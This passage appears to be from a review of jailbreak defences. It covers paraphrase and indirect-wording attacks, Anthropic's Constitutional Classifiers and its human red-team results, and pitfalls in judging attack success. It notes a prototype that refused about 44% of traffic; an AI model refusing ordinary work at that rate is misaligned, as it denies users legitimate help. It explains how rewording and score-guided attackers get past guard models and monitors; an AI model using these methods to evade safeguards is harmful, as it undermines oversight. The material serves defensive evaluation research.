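| Model | Original wording works when asked once | At least 1 of 1,000 paraphrases works | At least 100 of 1,000 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 4% |
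| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 92% | 69% |

On average, about 2.2% of the paraphrases worked on GPT-4o, but a persistent user could have found one that worked for two thirds of the requests. Repeating the original wording 100 times got a harmful response for only 3% of requests, so the paraphrases did not succeed only because they gave the user more attempts. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o and Gemma were trained on the original requests, which would explain why both handled the original wording so well.

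The models are now old. For related questions, the judge compared each response with the new question instead of the original request, so some successes may involve a different or milder request.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides newer evidence and avoids this problem. The study words each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect ways and samples eight responses to each version. Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It complied with 344 requests only when they were worded less bluntly. Two automated graders compared those answers with the original requests, and both found at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344, so the softer wording usually had not made the answers harmless.

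Training can reduce this weakness, at least in guard models. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, setting each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The next table shows the share of prompts each version flagged. The first column of results covers only indirect harmful requests that Gemma answers.

| Training data | Indirect harmful requests | Indirect harmless prompts | Harmful prompts from 24 other tests |
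|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% | 0.6% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 46.1% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 55.3% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 91.4% | 2.1% | 44.1% |

When only the harmful requests were worded indirectly, the guard model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three ways mostly corrected this.

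The last row shows the effect of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These came from OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal that consists mostly of indirect questions on sensitive subjects. Adding 1,350 of them eliminated the improvement on outside tests and reduced recall on requests that use persuasion from 36.1% to 3.5%. According to Karne, the guard model learned to treat the style of these prompts as a sign of safety, although persuasive attacks use the same style. Adversarial benign prompts therefore need harmful counterparts in similar wording, or the guard model may miss harmful requests written in that style.

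### Attackers who adapt to the finished defence

Fixed tests replay old attacks, often written for another model. A real attacker can find out what the current defence blocks and try something else. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest case for broad protection against such attackers, because their training starts from the content to block instead of a list of attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on data generated from a written policy, or constitution. For chemical weapons, the policy restricts subjects such as purifying controlled chemicals and permits others, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests covering these subjects, along with harmful and harmless responses. Other models translate and paraphrase the examples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques,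 and write new attacks from descriptions of those techniques.

One guard model reads the user's prompt. Another reads the chat model's response, predicts after each token whether the full response will be harmful, and can stop it partway. Checking the response plausibly helps against new attacks, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information no matter how the request is disguised. An attacker may try to have the answer written in code, so the researchers also trained the first guard model to block such attempts.

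To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system worked. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had counted and then let them retry once.

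About 183 people actively participated. The researchers estimate that the participants together spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious figure. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six by combining several reports.

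This result loosely limits how easy such jailbreaks were to find. If attackers found them at a constant average rate, zero successes in 3,242 hours would rule out a rate above roughly one per 1,080 hours, with 95% confidence. The calculation treats every hour as equal, although one unusually skilled attacker may accomplish as much as many others.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025. The company reported that participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on attacks in total, and that four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. This result is compatible with the earlier limit, which would have allowed for about three universal jailbreaks in that time. But the public test showed that the guard models could be beaten, which was still uncertain after thousands of earlier hours without a success.

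The prototype was also too cautious for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A revised system for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. These attempts used techniques and text changes that were not used to augment the training data, and some of the jailbreaks were new.

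This is impressive evidence of protection against unseen techniques, but the attacks were automated and did not adapt to the system's responses. The researchers also chose the guard models' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% figure is slightly too favourable.

Unlike the Egida experiments, Anthropic's study found that more kinds of text transformation in the training data generally improved performance. Both findings may be right, because the Egida experiments trained chat models on pairs that all favoured safe responses, while Anthropic trained classifiers on harmful and harmless examples. A classifier that has to tell harmful examples from harmless ones benefits more from variety than a model that can improve by refusing more often.

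Another experiment shows why testing a new defence on old attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts against several systems. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a chat model with ordinary safety training and 0.5% when both prototype guard models were added. Improved guard models did better, but the researchers caution that nobody had written these prompts to defeat the improved version.

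For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues again used human attackers recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs security testing programmes. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Nobody found a fully successful universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. This is therefore better evidence of protection against new attacks than a low score on a fixed test, although it covers only weapons-related questions.

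How well a guard model holds up can depend on how much the attacker knows. Although Kanwat's trained guard model had excellent results on held-out families, an automated attacker with access to its scores defeated it on 47 of 50 items. A company can keep its model's scores private, but it can't assume that a model that stops attackers without the scores will also stop attackers who have them.

### How measurement can mislead

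An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how responses are judged than on the attack itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. For attacks that used little-spoken languages, the success rate was 96.0% when any response without a common refusal phrase counted as harmful, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the responses, and 2.7% when a language model judged them using detailed grading instructions.

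The keyword rule was clearly wrong in many of these cases. For one of the models, the researchers examined one selected response to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing useful.

Detailed grading can also inflate scores. The most successful participants in Anthropic's first human test mostly exploited the scoring rubric, either by rewording questions until they seemed innocent or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Rubric scores may therefore overstate the danger, which is the opposite of the error a judge makes when it misses harmful answers.

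The number of attempts also changes the rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the same requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The language-model judge flagged at least one response as harmful for half of the requests, and the keyword rule did so for all of them. A developer comparing a model before and after training needs to use the same judge and the same number of attempts both times.

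Keeping the same judge creates another problem if that judge also selected the training data. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses in 1,000, but the judge detects only 80 of them. The difficulty filter keeps prompts that draw the kinds of harm the judge detects, and training reduces those responses from 80 to 4 but leaves the other 20. The measured rate then falls 20-fold, from 8% to 0.4%, while the true rate falls a little over fourfold, from 10% to 2.4%.

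Egida may have this weakness, because Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the test responses and probably also selected the unsafe answers for training. In a check on 1,000 responses, excluding cases that human annotators called uncertain, it agreed with the annotators 77.67% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (75.48%). Its mistakes may still follow a pattern, and training can exploit any mistake that it makes regularly. Using a different judge for the final test and having people check a sample would reveal some of these errors.

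Test prompts can also be too similar to the training data because the same generator wrote both, as in WildTeaming's own test. Karne found that training on harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings raised recall by 65 percentage points on new requests reworded by the same procedure, but by only 11 points on the 24 outside tests.

The problem affects harmless prompts too. Peng and colleagues trained their guard model with harmless prompts from WildChat and measured refusals on prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge that the low refusal rate may partly reflect a better fit to WildChat. Testing on harmless prompts from another source would have shown more clearly whether the guard model had become more accurate in general.

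Guard models can get credit for blocking requests that the chat model would have refused anyway. Karne tested four guard models and three monitors that read the chat model's internal activations. All seven caught a larger share of the requests the chat model refused than of those it answered. On indirectly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 had the widest gap of the four guard models, catching 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

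The next table shows what this means for Qwen3Guard before Karne's additional training. The last two columns are approximate because they come from rounded recall rates.

| Wording | Share of all 647 requests flagged | Requests Gemma answers | Answered requests the guard catches | Answered requests it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 40% | 340 | 88 | 252 |
| Direct | 89% | 71 | 49 | 22 |
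| Blunt | 99% | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Qwen3Guard scores almost perfectly on blunt requests, but it prevents only about nine answers from the chat model. It scores much lower on indirect requests, where it prevents about ten times as many answers but still lets 252 through.

The monitors tended to miss the same requests, so adding more of them helped less than one might expect. A developer who multiplied their separate miss rates would often overestimate the protection. When pairs flagged every prompt that either monitor flagged, with the total false alarm rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

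Karne proposes measuring recall separately on the requests that the chat model answers. A developer could apply this to the difficulty filter by running each harmful prompt through the chat model and prioritizing those that it answers and the guard model misses. Selecting prompts by the guard model's errors alone may fill the training set with requests that the chat model would never have answered harmfully.
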